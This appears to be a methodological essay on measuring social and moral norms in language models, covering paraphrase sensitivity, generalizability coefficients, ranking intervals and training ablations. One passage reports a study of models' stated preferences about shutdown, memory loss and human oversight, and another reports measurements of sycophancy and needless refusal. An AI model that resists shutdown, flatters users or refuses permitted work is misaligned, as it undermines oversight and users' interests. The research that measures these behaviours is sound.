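A change can easily fall between these categories, as a first-person retelling shows. The original item says that a young passenger stayed seated while an elderly woman stood. The retelling reads, "I stayed seated on the bus this morning while an elderly woman stood, and I still feel bad about it." The events are the same, but the passenger is now the narrator and expresses remorse.

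Remorse by itself should not change the verdict on the act, because feeling bad in the evening can't make staying seated in the morning any more acceptable. It does count in the passenger's favour if the question is whether he is an inconsiderate person. Remorse can also be evidence about the act, since people rarely feel guilty about a woman they never noticed. The retelling therefore suggests that the passenger saw her and could have stood up. A researcher can remove this difference by stating in both versions that he saw her and was fit to stand. If remorse still changes the verdict on the act, the model has failed a fair test of stability.

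Changing the speaker from the third to the first person may itself change the verdict. People who describe their own conflicts may leave out unflattering details, so a cautious judge might discount their story, and a model may go easier on someone who will read its reply. To separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of remorse, the researcher needs four versions, in the first and third person, each with and without remorse.

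In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested several such cases. They took 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then gave verdicts, which could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

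A sentence expressing guilt, such as "I feel like I messed up here", flipped 10.5% of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5%, so remorse made little difference on average. But in some posts the narrator's attitude mattered a great deal. One narrator had questioned whether an anxious girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea, and ended by asking for the forum's judgment. When Gemini replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The switch may be justified, because the forum judges the person as well as the act, and dismissing the girlfriend's complaint is arguably a further fault.

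Another added sentence was "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Sentences like this raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. On Bicchieri's account, a report of other people's disapproval is relevant evidence in a test of social norms, but should count for much less in a test of moral principles.

The largest effect came from retelling the posts in the first or third person, which flipped 24.3% of verdicts. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version kept the same speaker. It removed the references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the models chose from new labels that mentioned fault instead of assholes. This version flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version, which changed the speaker and also had new labels, flipped 27.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from the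 new labels and the removal of references to Reddit. The old and new labels also differ slightly in meaning, because someone can be within her rights and still behave like an asshole.

### The argument from instability

If verdicts change when the meaning doesn't, one might conclude that there was never a norm to measure. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A norm gives a verdict on a situation, however someone describes it.
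2. A model that encodes a norm therefore gives the same verdict under every description with the same meaning.
3. Models' verdicts differ between descriptions with the same meaning.
4. So models encode no norm about these situations, and a probe that reports one is measuring its own wording.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, where they argue that their results challenge the assumption that models have stable values. The first premise is plausible because the seat norm concerns passengers and seats, however people describe them. The third has some support from the Moral Bias Probe, in which pairs of wordings gave contradictory results on about a fifth of norms. Even so, the conclusion covers only the items on which verdicts changed, since a model that changes its verdict on reclining a seat may still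 be consistent about neglecting children.

One reply is that people are sensitive to framing too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which a pleasant smell made shoppers more helpful and lawnmower noise made people less helpful. These people probably did have a norm of helping, but it was one of several influences on them. The second premise is therefore too strong, and should be that a model gives the same verdict *unless something else interferes*.

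This reply is only partly convincing. Critics dispute the validity of such experiments, which concern smells and noise, not wording. People also show that they have norms by conforming to them and glaring at those who don't, whereas a researcher studying a model may have only its verdicts. If a slight rewording reverses most of those verdicts, a norm explains very little about them, even if it has some influence. To find out whether models are unusually sensitive to wording, researchers would have to give people the same rewordings.

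A second reply challenges the third premise by denying that the prompts were equivalent. This objection is strong for the retold Reddit posts but weak when only a comma has changed. It can also become circular, because a researcher who rejects every pair of wordings that produced different verdicts will always find that the remaining pairs agree.

A norm may be a distribution over verdicts. People in a group rarely agree completely, so a model whose verdict goes against the passenger 70% of the time might match a group in which 70% of people condemn the passenger. On this view, the probability of each verdict should stay the same, so a single changed verdict isn't evidence of instability.

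Let $p_w$ be the probability that the model condemns the passenger under wording $w$, let $W$ be the number of wordings and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_w$ over them. If the researcher picks a wording at random and records one verdict, the variance of that verdict has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w} p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{randomness within a wording}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w}(p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{differences between wordings}}$$

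Suppose Model A condemns the passenger with probability 0.7 under each of ten wordings, while Model B always condemns him under seven of the wordings and never under the other three. Both have an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.21. Model A's variance comes entirely from randomness within each wording, so its distribution is the same under all ten, whereas Model B's comes entirely from differences between wordings. The reply therefore answers the argument for Model A but not for Model B. Model A's 0.7 might still reflect indecision rather than a divided group, and only a comparison with people's judgments could show which.

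### Sixty answers to one dilemma

The calculation needs repeated answers to each version of a question. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a protocol for collecting them, which *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) describes and reuses. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule. The model receives the dilemma in three question forms, which ask it to pick A or B, to compare the two actions, or to repeat the action it chooses. Each form presents the actions in both orders, and the model answers every prompt ten times, which gives $3 \times 2 \times 10 = 60$ answers per dilemma.

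The score for an action $a$ in dilemma $x$ is its average share of the answers over the three forms $z$:

$$\hat p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{z} \hat p(a \mid z(x)).$$

Using both orders cancels any preference for one position, but the average hides disagreement between the forms, as the majority vote does in the Moral Bias Probe. If a model breaks the rule in 2 of 20 answers to one form, 4 of 20 to another and 18 of 20 to the third, its score is 0.4. By the formula above, differences between the forms account for 53% of the variance. Chance contributes a little to this percentage because there are only 20 answers per form, but researchers who follow the protocol could easily report the percentage beside the score.

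The protocol has two other limits. It varies the question but not the description of the dilemma, so it can't show whether paraphrasing the story would change the verdict. It also assigns a value of 0.5 to any form of the question for which a model never gives a valid answer, so a model that refuses to answer looks undecided. If a model answers the original dilemma but refuses an altered one, its score can shift without any change of verdict. Refusals and invalid answers were rare for most of the models Sauter and Schirmer tested, but not for Llama 2 7B.

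### Four studies that seem to disagree

Three of the four studies report that context changes models' verdicts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) instead finds that the content of models' answers is largely stable.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Size of effect | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22 | Added benefits, emotional detail or a close relationship to 302 dilemmas | Mostly 5–15 points toward breaking the rule | 132 people on 20 dilemmas, who shifted by 8–12 points |
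| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 4 | Made trivial edits, retellings and persuasive additions to 2,939 posts | 7.5%, 24.3% and 10.8% of verdicts flipped | None on the altered posts |
| Shaw and colleagues | 4 families, mostly small models | Added unrelated stories or images to three sets of moral questions | Over 30 points in one small model, mostly not significant for GPT-4.1 on everyday judgments | Only earlier experiments by others |
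| Kilov and colleagues | 8 | Added the same stories, irrelevant details or old chats to 1,000 cases | Similarity of 0.80–0.86, against 0.57–0.69 for unrelated cases | None |

In one of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of a gang. One version adds that killing him could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' screams, and a third makes the hostages the reader's own family. The first and third versions change the circumstances, so a shift in the verdict isn't a failure. Preventing more crimes is a new benefit, and many people believe they owe more to their families than to strangers. The screams are harder to classify, because anyone can guess that hostages are terrified.

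People shifted in the same direction as the models, but they responded most to the close relationship (12.2 points) and least to the added benefits (8.3 points). Most models responded most to the benefits. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control in which the added text was irrelevant, so we can't tell how much of a model's shift came from the new circumstance and how much from a longer prompt.

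They also conclude that a model can agree with people on the original dilemmas without responding to context as people do. Their evidence here is weaker. If the 132 participants were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 people judged each version of a dilemma. The measured shift in people's judgments of one dilemma would then have a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would correlate poorly with shifts measured this noisily.

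Shaw and colleagues placed a short story that was meant to be irrelevant before each dilemma, for example about a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and joined the two with "Later". For Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 points in clear-cut dilemmas. Neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too. Across the models, the largest average gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was somewhat over 10 points, so much of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all. Images caused shifts of less than 2 points.

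Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and in two model families it made the effect larger. Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3 4B suggested that an experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, then considered what such a person would probably do. A model that reads the question this way is predicting behaviour, and a bad mood is relevant to that prediction. Asking explicitly whether an action is acceptable would make this reading less likely, though Qwen3 4B also called more everyday actions wrong after unpleasant stories when asked about right and wrong.

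Kilov and colleagues reused these stories but asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, with and without the added text, instead of giving a verdict. They then matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. For each model, the average similarity was well above its score for pairs of unrelated cases.

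Stable features don't guarantee a stable verdict. A model could list the woman's age and the passenger's tiredness both times, yet give more weight to age in one answer and to tiredness in the other. The comparison with unrelated cases is also an easy test to pass, because a list can lose one important consideration and still resemble the original far more than it resembles a list about something else. Comparing the scores with the similarity between repeated answers to the unchanged case would be more informative. The number of features changed significantly for most combinations of model and added text. Kilov and colleagues think this reflects how finely the models divided the same content, but accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real change.

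The results also depend on which models are tested. The largest effects in the study by Shaw and colleagues came from models with three or four billion parameters. Kilov and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all at a high reasoning setting. When they tried a model with half a billion parameters, its similarity scores fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions. The two studies are therefore compatible, since larger models may pick out the same considerations whatever story comes first, while small models are easily distracted. None of the four studies measured how irrelevant additions affect the verdicts of models as recent as the eight in the study by Kilov and colleagues.

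Some of the disagreement arises because some scores measure shifts in probability and others count flipped verdicts. A rise in the probability of condemning the passenger from 10% to 25% leaves the more likely verdict unchanged, while a rise from 48% to 52% flips it. Flips are therefore common on contested items. For 200 of the Reddit posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how much each model's verdicts varied over repeated runs on the original text. Verdicts that varied more also flipped more often when the text changed, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model.

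Trivial edits probably did have a small effect, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after such edits to be within the models' ordinary inconsistency, which averages 8.3%. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a new run differs from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree, so the 7.5% should be compared with a figure closer to 3–6%. GPT-4.1 flipped 7.3% of its verdicts after trivial edits, although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts.

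They also report that the format of the task matters more than the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt, flipped 22.5%. These figures come from a sample with roughly equal numbers of each verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The sample therefore has a much larger share of fragile cases, so its flip rates aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% for trivial edits. The rates are still high for changes that add no information about the conflict.

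### Building and checking a set of equivalent wordings

Before writing paraphrases, a researcher should list the circumstances the verdict could depend on. For the seat norm, these include the woman's age, whether the passenger noticed her, whether he was fit to stand and whether other seats were free. The researcher should also decide whether the question is about the act or the person. A paraphrase belongs in the set only if it leaves all of this unchanged. "He refused to get up" doesn't qualify, because it implies somebody asked him.

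Each version should change one feature and keep the same answer labels, or the researcher won't be able to tell what changed the verdict. This also applies when a language model writes the versions. Gemini was told to remove only a non-essential sentence, but in one Reddit post about body image it deleted the narrator's height and weight, which many readers would consider relevant.

People then need to check the versions, and how well this works depends on what they are asked. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered Reddit posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. When they looked for unintended changes, one found them in 19 posts and the other in 8, and they agreed on individual posts no more often than chance would predict. A general question about the core conflict is too easy to answer with yes. It would be better to ask about each circumstance on the list, and to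 include some versions that deliberately change one to identify reviewers who aren't reading closely enough.

Researchers can check this more directly by collecting verdicts from people in the reference group, showing each person only one version of an item. If the verdicts differ between two wordings, the wordings may not be equivalent, or people may be sensitive to the framing. Asking other participants to compare the two wordings side by side can help distinguish these explanations. In either case, researchers can compare the difference in the model's verdicts with the difference in people's verdicts.

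Irrelevant additions need their own control. If adding a sad story changes the verdict, adding a neutral story of the same length shows how much of the change comes from the extra text alone. The test set should also include changes of circumstance that clearly reverse people's verdicts, such as an empty seat beside the woman.

The researcher should choose all the wordings before looking at any model's verdicts and run each one, including the original, the same number of times. If a wording later turns out to contain a mistake, the researcher should drop it for all models and report the scores with and without it.

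## How many wordings, norms and models a comparison needs

A researcher has to decide how many equivalent wordings to use and how many norms to test. More norms help if models differ mainly on particular norms, and more wordings help if each model reacts to particular wordings in its own way. Researchers can use *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, to find out which is the case and how large a study has to be.

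### What a score consists of

Models' responses to questions about norms can be analysed like marks on school essays. When pupils write on several topics and several examiners mark every essay, a mark depends on the pupil, the topic, the examiner and their combinations. For example, a pupil may know one topic well or have handwriting that one examiner dislikes. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) splits essay scores into these parts. For norms, the model replaces the pupil, the item replaces the topic and the wording replaces the examiner. The design is *crossed* if the comparison tests every model on every item in every wording.

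Suppose that models rate acts from 1 (fine) to 5 (very wrong). The rating by model $m$ under wording $w$ of item $i$ is

$$X_{mwi} = \mu + M_m + W_w + I_i + (MW)_{mw} + (MI)_{mi} + (WI)_{wi} + e_{mwi}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how much harsher this model is than the others, $W_w$ is how much harsher ratings are under this wording, and $I_i$ is how much worse this act is than the average act. The terms in brackets are interactions. The residual $e_{mwi}$ contains chance and any effect specific to one combination of model, wording and item.

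An interaction between model and wording, where a change of wording affects one model more than another, can reverse a comparison. Suppose Model A averages 3.0 under one wording and 3.8 under another, while Model B averages 3.4 and 3.6, with higher scores being harsher. An equal increase in both averages would leave the difference between the models unchanged, but the second wording raises A's average by 0.8 and B's by only 0.2. B therefore looks harsher under the first wording and A under the second.

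If all models answer the same questions, the terms $W_w$, $I_i$ and $(WI)_{wi}$ add the same amount to every model's score and cancel out of any comparison. With $V$ for variance and $n_w$ and $n_i$ for the numbers of wordings and items, the generalizability coefficient for comparing models is

$$G = \frac{V(\text{model})}{V(\text{model}) + \dfrac{V(\text{model}\times\text{wording})}{n_w} + \dfrac{V(\text{model}\times\text{item})}{n_i} + \dfrac{V(\text{residual})}{n_w n_i}}.$$

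It is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from stable differences between the models. It is close to 1 when another draw of wordings and items would give nearly the same comparison. Researchers estimate the variances from crossed data, usually with analysis of variance. They can't use the variance of the models' averages to measure the stable differences, because it also includes variance from interactions and chance, which the analysis subtracts.

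### Why more norms can't repair a single wording

Take invented variances of 0.04 for the model, 0.06 for model by wording, 0.10 for model by item and 0.40 for the residual.

| Wordings | Items | Prompts per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.78 |

For one wording and 100 items, the coefficient is $0.04/(0.04 + 0.06 + 0.001 + 0.004) = 0.38$. Using ten times as many items shrinks the last two terms to almost nothing, but raises the coefficient only to 0.40, because the 0.06 is divided by the number of wordings, not the number of items. If one model interprets "Is it OK to" more leniently than the others do, it will do so on all 1,000 items, so averaging over the items does not remove the error.

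With 100 items, eight wordings are enough for a coefficient above 0.80. In the table, the best way to divide 1,000 prompts is 25 wordings of 40 items. I would use more items and fewer wordings than that, because 40 items may leave out whole domains of conduct.

The formula also assumes that the wordings are a sample of the many that people might use. If a company will only ask its question in one wording, that wording's effect on the model's answers is part of what the company wants to know, not an error.

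Real variances can differ greatly from these. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording and its interactions explained only 2.7% of the variance in average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while differences between questions explained most of it. When models rated whether replies were safe, the choice of rating model explained the largest share of the variance, 43.8%. Messing left out one exam prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%, so the results depend on whether the wordings are equivalent.

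Neither task concerns norms, and the Moral Bias Probe's sensitivity scores can't be used to estimate the missing variances, because they also include changes that all models share. Researchers usually choose the number of wordings without such estimates. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses 6 to 12 paraphrases per item from the World Values Survey, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses five versions of each task. In the second study, wording moderately affected the values models reported but hardly affected their decisions in scenarios. A small crossed pilot, with perhaps ten wordings of each of 50 norms, would show whether five are enough for the question being studied.

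Repeating runs is a poor substitute for adding wordings. Repeated runs reduce chance variation and are needed to measure it. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one run per prompt can mistake chance for an effect of the prompt or model. But repeated runs do not reduce the interactions. *GYROval* describes an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one run to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

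### Five ways of asking about a model's preferences

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) applied the theory to what models prefer for themselves, rather than to social norms. Its 15 outcomes include shutdown, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing conversation. Earlier studies of such preferences had disagreed, but they used different models, outcomes and methods, so Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and varied only the method.

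Eight models completed five tasks for each outcome. In three of the tasks, they chose between two outcomes, predicted which they would choose, and stated a rate at which they would trade one outcome for another. In the other two, they collected points until the stated penalty became too high. One of these tasks gave the penalty in numbers and the other in words. Five runs of each combination produced 11,400 scored answers.

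Hung measured each model's profile, meaning the order in which it ranks the outcomes, and asked how much of what distinguishes one model's profile from another's survives a change of method. The variance was 0.0279 for the stable part, 0.1963 for the part that changed with the method, and 0.3279 for differences between runs. With five methods and five runs, the coefficient is

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25} = 0.348.$$

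The coefficient is 0.051 with one method and one run. Unlimited runs of that method would raise it only to about 0.12, for the same reason that 1,000 items can't make up for using a single wording. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods.

The figure of 38 is projected from very few cases. Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, so the analysis covers five. Two of the methods, choosing and predicting one's choice, are near duplicates, with profiles that correlated at 0.99. The two tasks with points correlated at 0.86, but choosing outcomes was almost uncorrelated with one of them (0.01) and negatively correlated with the other (−0.29). New methods that resemble the old ones would therefore add less than the formula assumes.

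The coefficient is also low partly because the five models resemble each other. Correlations between their average profiles ranged from 0.62 to 0.95, which leaves little variation for any method to detect. The same could easily happen with norms. If the variance between models in the invented example were 0.004 instead of 0.04, ten wordings and 100 items would give a coefficient of only 0.35, although each model's score would be just as precise. A low coefficient means a probe can't rank these models, which may matter little to someone who wants to know whether they all condemn theft.

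A single coefficient can hide large differences between topics. Hung found a coefficient of 0.894 for human oversight of the model, but could detect no stable difference between models for weight deletion and three other outcomes. Some of this spread must be chance, because each estimate comes from only five models, but researchers could usefully report separate coefficients for norms about different topics, such as family and public places.

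It is uncertain how far the result applies to norms. Trading points against a cost differs from a direct question much more than a paraphrase does, so the result doesn't show that a probe needs 38 wordings. The study is a better guide to what may happen when researchers compare norms measured by token probabilities in one paper with norms measured by free-form advice in another.

### Sixty thousand answers and five models

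Developers often place a model inside a *scaffold*, a program that calls it several times, for example to criticise its own draft. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores. Six models answered four sets of questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). None asked for verdicts on everyday conduct, so this too is only a related measurement.

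Two of the scaffolds lowered safety by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by an average of 7.3 points, but the direction of its effect varied between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with this scaffold, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Such interactions between model and condition make comparisons unreliable.

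To see whether one overall safety score could rank the models, Gringras calculated a coefficient with scaffolds in place of wordings and question sets in place of items. It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Even with 60,112 scored answers, the interval is too wide to tell whether the overall score is useless for ranking models or quite good at it.

The interval is so wide because the calculation uses only four question sets and five models, after one model was excluded for missing data. More answers from the same five models would make their scores more precise but reveal little about how much models in general differ. Even if the scores were exact and followed a bell curve, a variance estimated from five models would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. With 20 unrelated models, the interval would be about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. A researcher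 who wants to recommend a probe for ranking models should therefore test it on dozens of them, though a comparison of two named models needs only those two.

The estimate also changes with small decisions about the data. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy questions and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. Gringras projects 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 question sets, but this projection is very uncertain because the variances behind it are so uncertain.

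### How far rankings move

The closest evidence on norms comes from *GYROval*, which measures cultural values. Twenty models each chose between two defensible actions in 224 scenarios, in four roles: adviser, agent, someone choosing on a person's behalf, and judge of another person's behaviour. The models' rankings in these roles agreed more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both value scales. But between roles, T-lite moved from 19th place to 4th on one scale, and gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the other.

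Some of this movement is noise, because each role had its own scenarios, only 28 per scale. The agreement at the top could also be partly an artefact of the order of the options, which was always the same. An automatic check could identify the answer that raised the score in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them that answer came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore rank high in every role, whatever its values.

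Researchers can show how stable a ranking is by randomly resampling the study's wordings and items with replacement several thousand times and ranking the models each time. A table shouldn't list a model simply as 7th if it lands anywhere between 4th and 12th place. In a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on computer tasks, Messing found that the published intervals distinguished four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once he allowed for differences between the programs that run the models, he could not distinguish any of the pairs.

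### When to report a difference between two models

When two models answer the same items, the confidence interval for the difference between them should account for this. Suppose Model A agrees with the reference group on 82% of 1,000 norms and Model B on 79%. If a researcher treats these as two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 6.5 points, so there may be no difference. But if only A agrees with the group on 7% of the norms, only B on 4%, and both agree or both disagree with it on the rest, the difference depends only on that 11%, and the interval shrinks to between 0.9 and 5.1 points.

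In Gringras's results, the interval for one of the two scaffolds that lowered safety by 0.8 points runs from −1.7 to +0.2 if the calculation treats the answers with and without the scaffold as independent, but from −1.2 to −0.2 if it keeps answers to the same question together.

These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of wording. With the invented variances, one wording and 1,000 items, an interval based on items alone implies a standard error of 0.03 points for the difference between two models, but the true standard error is 0.35. Messing demonstrated the same problem with 4,676 pairs of replies that people had compared. Intervals from a single judging model and a single prompt missed the correct value more often as the sample grew, because the extra data made them narrower without moving them closer to that value. With 2,000 pairs, they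 contained it only 78% of the time instead of 95%.

With several wordings, the researcher can resample wordings and items together. Even then, a good coefficient doesn't guarantee that models ranked next to each other differ. With ten wordings and 100 items, the coefficient is 0.84, but the interval extends about 0.24 points either side of the measured difference between two models. Two models picked at random would differ by about 0.23 points on average, so the researcher would be unable to tell many pairs apart.

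Counting repeated runs as new evidence makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Most models in *GYROval* answered each scenario 30 times, nearly always in the same way. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

A study of 20 models allows 190 pairwise comparisons. If no two models differed, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about nine or ten false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. Holm's version applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/189 to the next smallest, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false findings and misses fewer real differences.

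The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two models are alike. To show that, the researcher has to decide beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter, and then check whether the interval for the difference lies within that margin. Gringras used a margin of 2 points, and both scaffolds that lowered safety by 0.8 points passed this test, even though their effects were statistically significant.

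Missing answers can rule out a comparison before any test. *STONIC* (2026), a study of values in 35 model configurations, set minimum requirements in advance, including one for how many answers must be usable. In one analysis, 17 to 23 configurations gave enough answers to calculate an effect, but none met that requirement. *STONIC* therefore attributes the lack of a finding to missing data and does not claim that the effect is zero.

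### Related models and changing versions

Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios in *GYROval* that both answered, so the study effectively covers 19 models. This case is extreme, but models often share a base model, training data or developer. Such overlap matters a great deal for claims about kinds of models, for example that larger ones are stricter about gossip, because ten versions of Llama are not ten independent pieces of evidence. It matters little when a researcher compares two named models.

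A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. If $n$ models come in families of $k$, and scores within a family correlate at $\rho$, the models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth $20/4.2$, or fewer than five.

Linguists have the same problem with related languages. They can add a term for each family to their statistical models, but *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that this ignores the structure within families and treats a young family like an ancient one. Some linguists therefore use a full family tree. Trees for language models are becoming possible too. The tree in *LLM DNA* (2025), built from measured distances between models without using their release dates, largely matched the models' known history. The tests in *Independence Tests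 for Language Models* (2025) can detect related models from their internal numbers, and confirmed that the leaked model Miqu-70B was related to Llama 2 70B. Outsiders can't run tests that need those numbers on closed models.

Knowing whether two models are related isn't enough to predict how similar their verdicts will be. In Hung's study, Llama 3.1 and Hermes, which share a base model, had profiles that correlated at only 0.05, although Hermes gave so few usable answers that its profile may be mostly noise. Unrelated models can also make the same errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated the teaching in school lessons and agreed with each other more than with expert raters. Hardy and Kim suspect that similar training text is the cause, but the models may also have agreed because they all read transcripts, while the experts watched videos. Either way, agreement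 among several models is weak evidence that they have identified a norm correctly.

The version of a model can change without the researcher's knowledge. Gringras found that 2,000 answers meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and dropped them. Together with the study's other exclusions, this changed the coefficient from 0.00 to 0.251. The study also tested a model under the name "mistral-large-latest", and a name like that may refer to a different model next year. Researchers should record the exact version, the provider and the dates of testing, check which model the provider reports having used, and test all models within a short period.

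### Whether items work alike in each model

A difference in average scores is hard to interpret if the items don't measure the same thing in both models. Psychologists call the required property *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025) explains how they test it with factor analysis, which assumes that respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \nu_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

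The trait $\theta_i$ might be strictness about manners. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on that trait, the intercept $\nu_j$ is the answer expected when the trait is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. If the intercepts differ between two groups, equally strict respondents from different groups give different answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore requires equal loadings and intercepts, or an equivalent condition for answers in ordered categories, before anyone compares the groups' averages.

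Questionnaires written for people can fail such tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models took a personality test and their answers lacked the five-trait structure found in people.

The formal test needs many respondents in each group, and a single model counts as one respondent no matter how many times it answers. The test could compare 40 base models with 40 chatbots, but not one chatbot with another. A related method looks for individual items that respondents of equal overall ability answer differently. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that this method is hard to apply to translated benchmarks because the language itself affects how well models do overall. The paper instead checks whether the items keep the same order in every language. A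 researcher comparing two models can likewise check whether both rank the acts similarly by severity, then examine the acts they rank differently.

Reverse-keyed items provide a second check. Suppose Model A appears to endorse a set of norms 0.8 points more strongly than Model B on forward items but 0.2 points less strongly on the reverse-keyed versions. The formulas of Meyer and colleagues then give a difference of 0.3 points in endorsement and 0.5 points in response bias. With forward items alone, the difference in norms would have looked almost three times as large.

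Researchers disagree about how strict these checks should be even when the subjects are people. *GYROval* reports that Welzel, whose index of values it adapts, and several others consider full invariance too demanding, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts conclusions. Norms are harder still, because an item that doesn't fit the others may reveal a real disagreement. If two models differ only on whether a passenger should give up a reserved seat, the item may be faulty, or one model may encode a stricter rule about reserved seats. The researcher can ask about the same situation in several wordings and with its reverse-keyed twin. If the gap disappears under most of them, it came from the wording. If it persists, it belongs in the results as a difference on that norm, not as part of a general difference in strictness.

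## Separating the effects of training method and training data

If one chatbot really does excuse the seated passenger more often than another, a developer will want to know what in their training caused the difference. Comparing the finished chatbots won't reveal the cause, because their makers started from different base models, used different training examples and algorithms, and chose different settings at each stage.

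Comparing models from a single family may not separate the effects of training method and training data. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave identical moral prompts to the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, an open model family, and found that some versions' choices matched their predictions of what people would do less than others' did. But instruction training and reasoning training use different examples as well as different methods, so either the examples or the methods could have caused the difference.

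*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares two chatbots built from the same Llama 3.1 weights, one by Meta and one by the research institute Ai2. The test measured how much an incentive pushed each model toward breaking a norm, beyond any change in the model's own judgment. The effect was 2.8 percentage points in Meta's chatbot and too small to detect in Ai2's. Because the base model was the same, the cause must lie in the later training, but the two training recipes differ in data, method and prompt format, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

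### Changing one factor at a time

A controlled experiment starts from one base model and changes a single factor, for example by training three copies on the same preference data with three algorithms. The researcher then gives the same probe to every *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to see when the model's verdict changed and whether it later changed back.

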